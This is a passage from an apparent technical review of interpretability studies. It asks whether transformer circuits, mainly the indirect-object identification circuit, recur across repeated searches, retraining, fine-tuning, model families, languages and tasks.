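The control also shows why a single cut-off for overlap won't work. An overlap of 0.211 came from two different mechanisms in a tiny model, and 0.385 came from repeated searches for one mechanism in Pythia-1.4B. Without the repeated searches, both would probably look like evidence of different mechanisms.

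### A second task and the remaining doubts

The researchers extracted another 75 circuits for subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose "is" or "are" when a noun of the opposite number separates the subject from the verb. In the three bands with matched word lengths, 94% to 99% of the gain from band-specific edges transferred. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions gave 99.6% to 103.8% of the full circuits' accuracy on average. Circuits for rare words were no longer consistently larger, and the uneven transfer reversed direction in four of the five models, so these two patterns seem specific to the copying task.

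The study covers one family of fairly small models and two simple tasks. On the copying task, the transfer tests would probably miss an advantage smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The circuits don't distinguish between token positions, so an edge that two bands use at different positions counts as shared, which could make transfer look better than it is. A shared head may also do different things on different prompts. Franco and colleagues found that heads in the IOI circuit received different information in different groups of prompts.

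### Retraining the same architecture

Repeated searches measure the variation within one set of weights. Retraining the same architecture from a different random start adds another source of variation, which Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured in 26 configurations in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 50 copies of each configuration with two, four or eight layers, and five copies of each with twelve layers, the same number as GPT-2 Small. The configurations also varied in the number of heads, whether they had MLP blocks, and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights in training).

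Since the numbering of heads is arbitrary, they matched heads by where they attend. For each prompt, a head produces a table of attention weights between token positions. Bali and colleagues took the cosine similarity between two heads' tables, which is 1 if the patterns are identical, and averaged it over 100 prompts. They then found the best match for each head in the same layer of every other copy:

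stability of a head = average, over the other copies, of its similarity to the best match

In one eight-layer model, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. A score of 0.70 is weaker agreement than it sounds, because attention weights are never negative, so unrelated heads can't score below 0, and choosing the best match raises the score further.

In models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers widened with depth. Letting heads match across layers raised the scores only slightly. Stability also fell as prompts became longer.

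In GPT-2 Small, the induction and S-inhibition heads of the IOI circuit are in this middle range, while the name movers come later. If the pattern holds for IOI, the steps that identify the repeated name may be harder to find again in a retrained copy than the final copying step. This is only a guess, because Bali and colleagues compared attention patterns on general prompts and did not search for circuits. Heads with the same attention pattern can also copy different information.

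Stability also depends on how the model was trained. Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, made heads clearly more stable in the deeper models but barely changed how well those models predicted text. Models that perform similarly can therefore differ in how stable their heads are. The residual stream scored higher for stability than the heads, but Bali and colleagues used a different similarity measure for it, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

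### The size of a circuit depends on the target

A comparison can even reverse when the required faithfulness changes. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, a standard model and a robust model started from the same GPT-2 Small weights and continued training on the same text. Adversarial training also prepared the robust model for small, deliberately harmful changes to the vectors that represent its input. Both models preferred the right name on more than 99% of IOI prompts.

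The apparent effect of adversarial training on circuit size depended on the faithfulness target. At 70% faithfulness, the standard model needed 512 edges and the adversarially trained, or robust, model needed 1,000. At 85% they needed the same number, and at 90% and 95% the robust model's circuit was a quarter and an eighth the size of the standard model's. These counts are rough because the study tested only certain circuit sizes, but the other robust models that passed its checks also had smaller circuits at high faithfulness, and the result held on a second body of training text.

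### Requirements for a fair rerun

A fair comparison starts with repeated searches of each model on newly drawn prompts. Suppose the circuits found in a model and its fine-tuned copy have an overlap of 0.40. That is weak evidence of a change if circuits from repeated searches of the original overlap by 0.45, and much stronger evidence if they overlap by 0.80. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches, or at least five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that most of them find. This takes a lot of compute with ACDC, which needed about 736 GPU-hours for the 75 copying circuits.

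Researchers should also fix the stopping rule before comparing circuits. The same τ can give different levels of faithfulness in different models, so using one value for every model isn't enough. In the Pythia experiments, the chosen thresholds differed by a factor of about six. It is safer to set a faithfulness target, score single edges, and report circuit size at several targets. Transfer seems less sensitive to the threshold than size is. On the copying task, moving to the next threshold up or down changed circuit size by a factor of two to three, but changed the share of the gain that transferred by at most 5.5 percentage points.

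Researchers then need to test whether the circuits transfer to other models. This is fairly simple for a fine-tuned copy, because its attention heads keep their positions, so researchers can apply the original model's circuit to it directly. In separately trained models, they must first match components by function, and any overlap they report depends on how they do this.

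## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia and fine-tuned models

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium, a separately trained model with 24 layers and about three times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. They chose the larger model because GPT-2 Small does badly on a second task they wanted to compare with IOI. They repeated Wang and colleagues' path patching from the start and matched heads by function.

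The search was manual, although a program ran each patch. Working backwards from the output, the researchers found the name movers, then three inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13 that affect the name movers' queries, and finally the duplicate-token and induction heads that affect the inhibition heads' values. At each step they chose which heads to follow and whether to follow their queries, keys or values, then inspected attention patterns to decide what each head does. Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 Small guided these choices.

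GPT-2 Medium scored the right name above the wrong one on all 1,000 prompts, and Merullo and colleagues report that every type of component in the original circuit is active in it. One type, the negative name movers, works differently. These heads lower the score of the right answer in GPT-2 Small, but the only active one in GPT-2 Medium, 19.1, attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of the wrong answer. It contributes more to the logit difference than any other head, and its queries depend on mostly different heads than the name movers' queries do.

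### The same heads on a question about colours

Each prompt in the second task, Colored Objects, gives a solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three listed colours, but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues traced this circuit by hand too and compared it with the IOI circuit, using the most important 2% of heads at each stage of patching. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits combined, 25 (78%) were in both. The three inhibition heads and head 19.1 were only in the IOI circuit, while three "content gatherer" heads were only in the colour circuit. The content gatherers use the question to direct the name movers' attention towards certain tokens, whereas the inhibition heads direct it away from others. The 2% cut-off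 was the smallest that kept the components of both circuits, and the researchers warn that there is no settled way to measure overlap. Overlap can be much lower, as only 3 of the 18 components in GPT-2 Medium's Greater-Than circuit also belonged to its IOI circuit.

The inhibition heads were active on the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours and so gave the name movers no useful signal. If the IOI account is right, a better signal from these heads should make the name movers ignore the wrong colours. To test this, the researchers forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to divide their attention between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and no previously correct answer became wrong. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 raised it to 78.1%.

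The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers used the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. Head 19.1 lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so making it attend to the wrong colours was almost bound to improve accuracy. The effect on the name movers is better evidence. After the intervention, their attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as the IOI account predicts. Inhibition heads therefore seem to influence name movers even on prompts that have nothing to do with people's names.

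A preliminary check on GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL covered only the heads that affect the output directly. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. But four of the ten IOI heads in GPT-2 XL acted as name movers on both tasks, and a fifth acted as a negative name mover on both. Comparing only the head numbers in the two lists would have missed this similarity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that two tasks are less likely to use exactly the same heads in a larger model because it has more paths from input to output.

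### An automated search across Pythia's training

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) automated much more of the work. They used Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, which released 154 checkpoints of each model, saved over the course of training on 300 billion tokens. At each checkpoint of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they ran EAP-IG and then searched for the smallest set of top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance, using at most 5% of its edges. For IOI they used 70 prompts, and in the corrupted versions "Mary" gave the drink instead of "John".

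This search finds heads but doesn't identify their roles, so Tigges and colleagues scored each head for every role they expected to find, mostly using tests from earlier papers.

| Role | Test | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | If the head attended fully to a name, would that name be among the five highest-scoring output tokens? | yes for over 10% of names |
| Copy suppression | How much of the head's effect comes from lowering the scores of words it attends to that the model already expects? | over 10% |
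| Induction | How strongly does it attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one? | above average |
| Duplicate-token | How strongly does it attend to the earlier copy itself? | above average |
| S-inhibition | Does corrupting its position signal lower the logit difference and move the name movers' attention from "Mary" to "John"? | both |

The copy-suppression score needs some explanation. Copy suppression heads lower the scores of words that appear earlier in the text and that the model is about to repeat, and GPT-2 Small's negative name movers are of this kind. The score is

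1 − D_CS / D_avg

where D_avg is the KL divergence from the full model when an average replaces the head's output, and D_CS is the divergence when only its copy suppression remains. If D_avg is 0.10 and D_CS is 0.02, copy suppression accounts for 80% of what the head does.

The researchers then worked out the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M by path patching, following Wang and colleagues. They divided it into three steps and measured how much of each step the labelled heads explain. For the last step, they summed the absolute direct effects of the name movers and copy suppression heads on the output, then divided by the same sum for all heads. If the labelled heads' absolute effects added up to 3.5 and those of the other heads to 1.5, the share would be 70%. The other two shares measure how much of the input to the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads, and how much of the input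 to the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads.

With these measures, the researchers could study other checkpoints and models without tracing each circuit again. They tested every checkpoint of Pythia-160M after the circuit had formed, and about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. They left out Pythia-70M, which doesn't learn the task.

### Stable roles, changing heads

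The name movers and copy suppression heads explained over 70% of the last step, and the shares for the other two steps were generally above 50%. The shares did not change dramatically during the rest of training. Name movers, S-inhibition heads and copy suppression heads appeared in every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens regardless of model size, during or just before the models' improvement on IOI.

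The heads that filled these roles did change. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues suspect the same kind of self-repair as in GPT-2 Small, where backup heads compensate for missing name movers, but they did not test this. Both models have 12 layers, yet head 4.6 is in layer 4, while GPT-2 Small's name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Searching for name movers only around the same depth would have missed it.

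Pythia-160M's IOI circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike those of the larger models. It apparently uses only induction heads to detect the repeated name. The prompts were the same for every model, so the choice of corruption alone doesn't explain the difference.

Copy suppression also has the opposite effect from its effect in GPT-2 Small. By the time the residual stream reaches the copy suppression heads in Pythia, both names already have high scores, and the heads favor the right answer by lowering the score of the name that occurs more often, "John". Head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium has the same effect, and in both models the heads largely bypass the S-inhibition signal that the name movers use. GPT-2 Small, the source of the reference circuit, therefore looks like the exception. But part of the pattern in Pythia may come from how Tigges and colleagues selected heads. They kept a head in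 this analysis only if corrupting it lowered the logit difference, which excludes any copy suppression head that works against the right answer.

Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit, averaged over checkpoints, was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for Greater-Than and 0.6 for choosing a gendered pronoun. With only six model sizes, a correlation of 0.72 is not statistically significant by the usual standard, though the correlation was positive for all four tasks. The researchers think that in larger models more heads take on the same role, rather than each head becoming more specialised. They measured circuit size only at a faithfulness target of 80%, and a different target could change the comparison.

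### What a test for known roles can miss

The role scores can only find roles that somebody has already described. If a larger Pythia model used a new kind of head to identify the repeated name, that head would be left unlabelled. Based on the shares, such heads could account for as much as 30% of the last step and up to about half of the other two. A share of 55% is therefore good evidence that the old mechanism is present, but only weak evidence that it is the whole mechanism.

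The shares stayed level over training, which is evidence that the algorithm is stable. If training had replaced it with another algorithm, the labelled heads would have lost their influence and the shares would have fallen. The shares are weaker evidence that the heads closely resemble those in GPT-2 Small, because the thresholds are low. A head in Pythia can count as a name mover if it copies just over 10% of names and affects the output, whereas GPT-2 Small's name movers copied almost every name.

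All the Pythia models learned from the same data and have nearly the same design, which may explain much of their similarity. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether their results are limited to this family. The rerun in GPT-2 Medium is slight evidence that the results extend further, since the same main roles appear in that model and it was trained on different data. But the researchers in that case also knew which roles to look for.

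### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is an easier test because it starts from the original weights. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2 Small on 6,360 IOI sentences for up to 100 epochs (passes through the data). They looked for the circuit again at several points during training, using manual path patching. They knew of ACDC and EAP but preferred to follow the original procedure.

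The table gives average logit differences. The last column shows how far the newly found circuit's score is from the original circuit's when both run in the fine-tuned model.

| Epochs | Full model | New circuit | Gap between new and original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.32 | 6.22 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 11.56 | 11.50 | 2.20 |
| 10 | 15.51 | 15.26 | 1.48 |
| 25 | 19.47 | 19.45 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 26.83 | 26.65 | 0.41 |

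With fine-tuning, the logit difference rose from about 3.55 to 26.83, far more confidence than the task needs, and the original heads were still responsible for most of the model's performance. The gap between the original and new circuits was about 19% of the new circuit's score after three epochs and under 2% after 100, even though more heads had joined. Chhabra and colleagues call this "circuit amplification". Name mover 9.9 attended less to "John" after fine-tuning, and head 10.10, formerly a backup, began to work as a regular name mover. The negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score, also grew stronger, even after long training. The new circuits were more faithful than the original, falling short of the full model by at most 0.25, compared with 0.46. However, the researchers measured all this on samples from the fine-tuning data, so the size of the improvement may not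 carry over to other prompts.

They next trained the model on corrupted sentences, including a dataset in which a random name replaced the correct final name. After three epochs, the model's logit for "Mary" on an example prompt was still slightly higher than its logit for "Elizabeth", who wasn't in the sentence (21.70 against 21.40). But the name movers could no longer copy the right name, and the researchers traced this to the S-inhibition heads, which now suppressed attention to both names. A model can therefore give the right answer for a while after the mechanism behind it has largely broken down.

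In a second dataset, the sentences ended with the repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs of fine-tuning, the logit difference fell to −11.06. The name movers now copied the repeated name, the negative name movers opposed them by lowering that name's score, and the S-inhibition heads no longer had a significant effect. The researchers found no significant change with a third dataset, which replaced the second mention of the subject with an unrelated name, even though this should have disrupted the heads that detect repetition.

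Most of the damage was in heads that already belonged to the circuit. These heads had the largest effects when Chhabra and colleagues copied attention patterns from the corrupted model into the original, one head at a time. Retraining the corrupted models on clean sentences restored the heads' original roles, and the circuits found afterwards had a faithfulness of 95% and 96%. The old mechanism was evidently still easy to recover, but this doesn't show that training from scratch would produce it again, because the corrupted models retained most of what GPT-2 Small had learned.

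Fine-tuning on other text had less effect. In versions of GPT-2 Small trained on instructions, mathematics papers and Wikipedia articles, the full models had logit differences of 5.39, 4.50 and 3.46, and the circuits' faithfulness was 98%, 96.8% and 100%. The study used an automated search only for the Greater-Than task, where EAP-IG found a circuit similar to the original after three epochs of training on the task. The circuit put 84 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, compared with 95 points for the full model.

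### Larger transformers

Three studies from 2026 test the task on larger models, the newest of which date from 2024. The broadest, *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026), examines GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. It looks for a "core" rather than comparing heads. A core is a small set of directions in a layer's activity that is both sufficient and necessary for the model to perform a task.

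The method runs many prompts and collects the layer's activity in a matrix H, with one row per prompt and the average subtracted. A second matrix, J, holds the gradients of the relevant outputs with respect to that activity. Singular value decomposition of the product

H Jᵀ

then finds the directions that both vary between prompts and affect the output. A direction that varies a lot but has no effect scores low, as does one that could affect the output but never varies. The top few directions form the candidate core. Schiffman checks that the model still performs the task when the layer keeps only the core, and that performance drops to near chance when the layer loses it.

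A test on three tiny transformers shows why this can find similarities that a comparison of parts would miss. All three learned the same simple random process from different starting weights. Their cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, with overlaps of only 0.02 to 0.04. But after the best linear matching between the cores, their activities correlated at about 0.99, which means the models held the same information in different coordinates.

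On IOI, all six language models had compact cores at two sites, and a linear operator that maps the first core to the second transferred between model families. This is the broadest evidence so far that different transformers solve the task in a similar way, and it doesn't depend on a list of known head roles. It concerns the algorithm, which is the most abstract standard for calling two mechanisms the same. Any model that solves IOI must represent which name to output, so we should expect some agreement between cores after a linear matching. The operator's transfer is stronger evidence because it concerns a step of the computation, but two models could carry out the same step with quite different heads.

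In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) disabled heads one at a time in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. Venkatesh ranked the heads on 20 sentences and counted how many it took to reduce the logit difference by 80%.

| Model | Layers | Logit difference | Layer of most important head | Heads for 80% damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.290 | 8 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 0.408 | 12 | 2 |
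| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 0.546 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 0.389 | 23 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 1.368 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.791 | 0 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, twelve heads share two sets, so disabling one set affects six heads. If the experiment disabled a whole set, "one head" in Qwen is not comparable to one head in Pythia, where every head has its own keys and values. The two families also differ in their training data, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the paper can't separate the effects of architecture and training.

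The head in layer 0 is probably not the counterpart of a name mover, because there are no earlier heads from which it could receive an S-inhibition signal. Disabling one set of keys and values in layer 0 of Qwen2.5-1.5B also reduced accuracy on simple factual questions to 1.7%, which suggests general damage to the model's processing of its input. Venkatesh's control doesn't rule this out, because it disabled random heads in the middle layers. The study also didn't test what any of the heads do. Its logit differences are low, and the difference of 0.290 in Pythia-160M means that the right name was only about a third more probable than the wrong one.

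Automated edge searches can run on models of this size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applies EAP and EAP-IG to IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tests each circuit on other versions of the task. One circuit in the Qwen model, found on prompts that name "Mary" before "John", scored 0.96 on prompts of that kind, 0.86 with the names in the other order and 0.67 with three people. These scores measure how well a circuit carries over to new prompts, but they don't show which of its edges lead to a name mover.

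## Circuits compared across model families and across tasks

Researchers who reran IOI on new models had Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 Small as a guide. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) chose a task with no such detailed template. They prompted the model with number comparisons such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" and compared its logits for "Yes" and "No". They preferred this to the older Greater-Than task because their version depends less on continuing a pattern.

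### Comparing numbers in three model families

Bhardia and colleagues tested four Qwen models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct (1.7 to 9 billion parameters). All six models answered at least 98% of 1,000 random prompts correctly. The clean prompts had the answer "Yes", and the researchers swapped the two numbers to make the corrupted prompts. They then copied each head's clean output at the last position into the corrupted run. They measured how much of the difference between the two runs this removed, where 0 means no change and 1 means full recovery.

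The first model tested was Qwen2.5-3B, where head 24.5 scored 0.37, head 24.7 scored 0.20, and no other head scored above 0.08. The same two heads scored highest when the numbers had two or eight digits instead of four.

To find out whether these heads create the answer or pass it on, the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Along the main direction, the output of each head clearly separates "Yes" prompts from "No" prompts. The residual stream does not separate them when it enters layer 24, but does when it enters layer 25. Adding more of this direction to a head's output shifted the model's preference roughly in proportion and often flipped the answer.

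Path patching then showed that head 20.12 feeds both heads, with effects of 0.15 and 0.10. Head 24.5 in turn contributes most to a neuron in layer 30 that favours "Yes", and head 24.7 to a neuron in layer 31 that favours "No".

The table gives the two strongest heads in each model, with their scores, and the first layer whose input separates the two answers.

| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Second strongest | Answers separate at layer |
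|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 (0.32) | 17.11 (0.28) | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.20) | 25 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | 19 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | 13 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 42 | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | 18 (partly) |

In all four Qwen models, the answer becomes visible about two thirds of the way through the network, immediately after the strongest head. In Llama and Gemma, it becomes visible about two fifths of the way through, before the strongest head, so that head can only strengthen a signal already there. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that two models can perform a task equally well with different mechanisms.

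The evidence for a difference in timing is stronger than the evidence that only Qwen concentrates the computation in a few heads. Llama's strongest head scored 2.6 times as high as its second strongest, a larger lead than in any of the Qwen models, although Bhardia and colleagues write that no head in Llama or Gemma stands out sharply. Their description is accurate for Gemma. They left both models out of the path patching because they saw no clear set of heads to trace, so the components that write the early signal in Llama and Gemma remain unknown.

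The Qwen models also resemble one another less closely than the summary suggests. In Qwen3-1.7B, one earlier head feeds the two main heads, much as in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen3-4B, the strongest reported connection scored only 0.02, and it starts at head 22.6, not 22.5. The comparison includes only one Llama model and one Gemma model, so differences between families are hard to tell from differences between individual models.

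Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, reports a similar disagreement on IOI. Xu grouped heads by where they attend and disabled one group at a time in three models that each use about 1 billion parameters per token. In Pythia 1B, disabling the previous-token heads lowered accuracy the most, by 82 percentage points. The largest drop in OLMo 1B (32 points) came from disabling heads that attend to the subject, as S-inhibition heads do, and the largest in OLMoE (18 points) came from disabling heads that attend to the correct name.

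This is fairly weak evidence of three different mechanisms. A head's attention pattern doesn't establish its role, and Pythia's previous-token heads are mostly in early layers, where disabling them may damage much more than performance on IOI. Xu also found that GPT-2 Small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3%, so something in Xu's set-up may have made the task harder.

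### The same task in English and Chinese

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found much closer agreement between two models trained on different languages. It compared GPT-2 Small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of parameters, on IOI prompts in English and Chinese translation. GPT-2 Small preferred the right name on 99.5% of prompts and the Chinese model on 84.5%.

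Using path patching, the researchers found similar circuits in both models, with heads that detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads and name movers. These heads are in different positions in the two models, so the researchers matched them by function. They also checked some of the roles directly. When they disabled head 7.0, an S-inhibition head in the Chinese model, the name movers promoted both names instead of favouring the right one.

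The main difference is that the Chinese model has no negative name movers. It has a copy suppression head, 11.2, which lowers the score of the repeated name. Copy suppression heads in Pythia do the same, so the difference probably has little to do with the Chinese language.

Zhang and colleagues also compared English and Chinese IOI within one multilingual model, BLOOM-560M. They used an automated method that needs no corrupted prompts. It measures how much each head contributes to the residual stream and counts how often that contribution passes a threshold. Across heads, the English and Chinese counts had a correlation of 0.72.

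As a control, Zhang and colleagues ran the same method on an unrelated English task about verb tenses. Its counts correlated at 0.48 with those for English IOI, so a good part of the agreement between the languages would have appeared even if the tasks had nothing in common. Many of the heads that English IOI shared with the control were also active on Chinese IOI, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that these heads may be important for a wide range of tasks.

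The tense task also let them look for parts of the model that only one language needs. In English, the model has to complete "Now I walk. Yesterday I also" with "walked", whereas in Chinese the verb stays the same. They used another multilingual model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, because BLOOM did badly on the Chinese version.

In both languages, the model uses a group of heads in layer 21 to promote the verb from the prompt. Disabling these heads pushed English past-tense verbs down the model's ranking by an average of 142 places and Chinese verbs by 202. Two heads in layer 19 are active mainly in English, where they promote past-tense verbs in general and suppress present-tense ones.

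The late MLP blocks show the clearest difference between the languages. Disabling those in layers 20 to 23 reduced the model's accuracy in choosing between the two English forms from 97% to 47%, about the same as guessing. In Chinese, the share of prompts where the model ranked the right verb first barely changed, from 25.1% to 24.2%. But the model was already failing on three quarters of the Chinese prompts, so this is a weaker test than it seems. Zhang and colleagues did not run the tense task on the separately trained pair, so it is unknown whether two such models would divide the work in the same way.

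### Does a circuit belong to its task?

The control in BLOOM raises a problem for any rerun. If circuits for unrelated tasks share many components, finding the same kinds of component in two models may reveal little about how either solves the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested this on a larger scale.

They used five models with at most 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked all nodes with EAP-IG or relevance patching (RelP) and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit consisted of the nodes in at least half of its prompts' circuits. They did this once with attention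 heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, and once with single MLP neurons.

*Reuse* measures how much the circuits for different prompts have in common:

reuse = average over prompts of (nodes in both the prompt's circuit and the task's circuit) / (nodes in the prompt's circuit)

If a prompt's circuit has 70 nodes and 62 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse for that prompt is 89%.

*Necessity* measures whether disabling the circuit does more harm than disabling the same number of heads and MLP blocks chosen at random from outside it:

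necessity = (accuracy with the random nodes disabled − accuracy with the circuit disabled) / accuracy of the full model

Suppose the full model gets every prompt right, disabling the random nodes reduces accuracy to 80%, and disabling the circuit reduces it to 20%. Necessity is then 0.6.

The *specificity gap* compares the circuit with those of other tasks:

specificity gap = loss of accuracy when the task's own circuit is disabled − average loss when another task's circuit is disabled

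If disabling the IOI circuit lowers performance on IOI by 60 percentage points, and disabling the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point. The IOI circuit would be necessary for IOI, but hardly more so than a circuit found for another task, such as addition.

The table gives the results, with medians for reuse and averages for the other two measures.

| Nodes | Method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
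|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

The circuits of heads and MLP blocks recur reliably from prompt to prompt, and disabling the ones EAP-IG finds clearly harms the model's performance. But disabling another task's circuit does about as much damage as disabling the task's own. For RelP, the two differ by 5.4 points on average, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where the gap is about 13 points. It is close to zero in the other three models.

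Li and Subramani disabled nodes by setting their output to zero. This can harm a model in ways unrelated to the task, so they repeated the tests using average values from corrupted prompts instead. The gaps for heads and MLP blocks rose only to 1.6 points with EAP-IG and 6.9 with RelP, so the use of zeros doesn't explain the result.

The search method affected which nodes were in a circuit more than the task did. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. Comparing an EAP-IG circuit from one model with a RelP circuit from another could therefore make a shared mechanism look like two different ones. Using EAP-IG on both models could make different mechanisms look like the same one, because its circuits look alike even when the tasks are different.

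Some of this overlap follows from the size of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, and a per-prompt circuit is limited to 24 nodes. Nearly all the nodes EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, which gives an overlap of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are. Boolean logic and IOI had identical circuits in the Gemma models. The effect is weaker in Llama and Qwen, where the circuits contain more attention heads, but the shared nodes still make up 45% to 49% of two tasks' circuits combined.

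### Neurons and features

Smaller nodes give more task-specific circuits. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit lowers performance on that task by almost 30 points more than disabling another task's neuron circuit does. But the neurons are rarely the same from one prompt to the next. Those that recur in at least half the prompts make up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit, so researchers have practically no fixed list of neurons to look for again, even within one model.

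Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks except in the case of IOI, where disabling the circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged. A test with features from sparse autoencoders suggests why. These features are often easier to interpret than neurons, so they might both recur across prompts and be specific to one task. Li and Subramani tested this on Gemma 2 2B, using features of the residual stream after each layer.

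The features behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons in the same model, and most of the difference came from addition. The average specificity gap was 28.3% of the full model's accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to inspect. A larger set of features didn't raise reuse on the three tasks where the researchers tried it.

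On IOI, Li and Subramani disabled the 256 features that recurred in at least half the prompts, and the model still got every answer right. When they instead disabled each prompt's own top-ranked features, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change from prompt to prompt.

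That is plausible, because a feature for "Mary" can't help when the answer is "Susan". The features for the two names could still play the same role in their circuits, so the 17.3% reuse figure may understate how similar the circuits are. Measuring that similarity would require grouping features by role, as researchers do with attention heads.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) found similar specificity in another feature-level experiment. Disabling the features for facts about countries mostly left other tasks at or near full accuracy. Features for changing a verb's form were less specific, and disabling them reduced accuracy on other tasks to as low as 62% to 73%.

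### General machinery as a rival explanation

Li and Subramani found that 17 nodes in Llama 3.2 3B were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Li and Subramani suggest that the MLP blocks do general work, such as retrieving stored knowledge or turning tokens into a form that later layers can use, but did not test this.

The three heads show how a general-purpose component could pass for part of a known circuit. Head 4.10 sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern that researchers call an attention sink. Head 15.18 sends 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, and what it attends to depends on the task. In IOI, 47% of its attention goes to the names. In Boolean logic, 47% goes to the words "true" and "false", and in addition, 34% goes to the digits. (Head 9.21 lies between these two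 patterns.)

Results from tasks other than IOI suggest that head 15.18 gathers whatever information the current prompt requires. On IOI, it attends from the end of the sentence to the names, so it would look like a name mover to somebody who studied only that task. Li and Subramani examined where the head attends but not what it writes, so a copying test might even confirm the name-mover label.

If every transformer needs some parts for almost any text, a search will find counterparts of those parts in almost any new model. Finding them would be evidence that both models process language in broadly similar ways, but not that they solve IOI with the same mechanism. High faithfulness wouldn't show that either, because a circuit can't work without these general parts.

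Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies of reuse, including Merullo and colleagues' work on Colored Objects, did not distinguish a shared algorithm from components that every task needs. The objection is reasonable, but it applies less to Merullo and colleagues, who found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits had little in common and also tested a prediction about how the inhibition heads affect the name movers.

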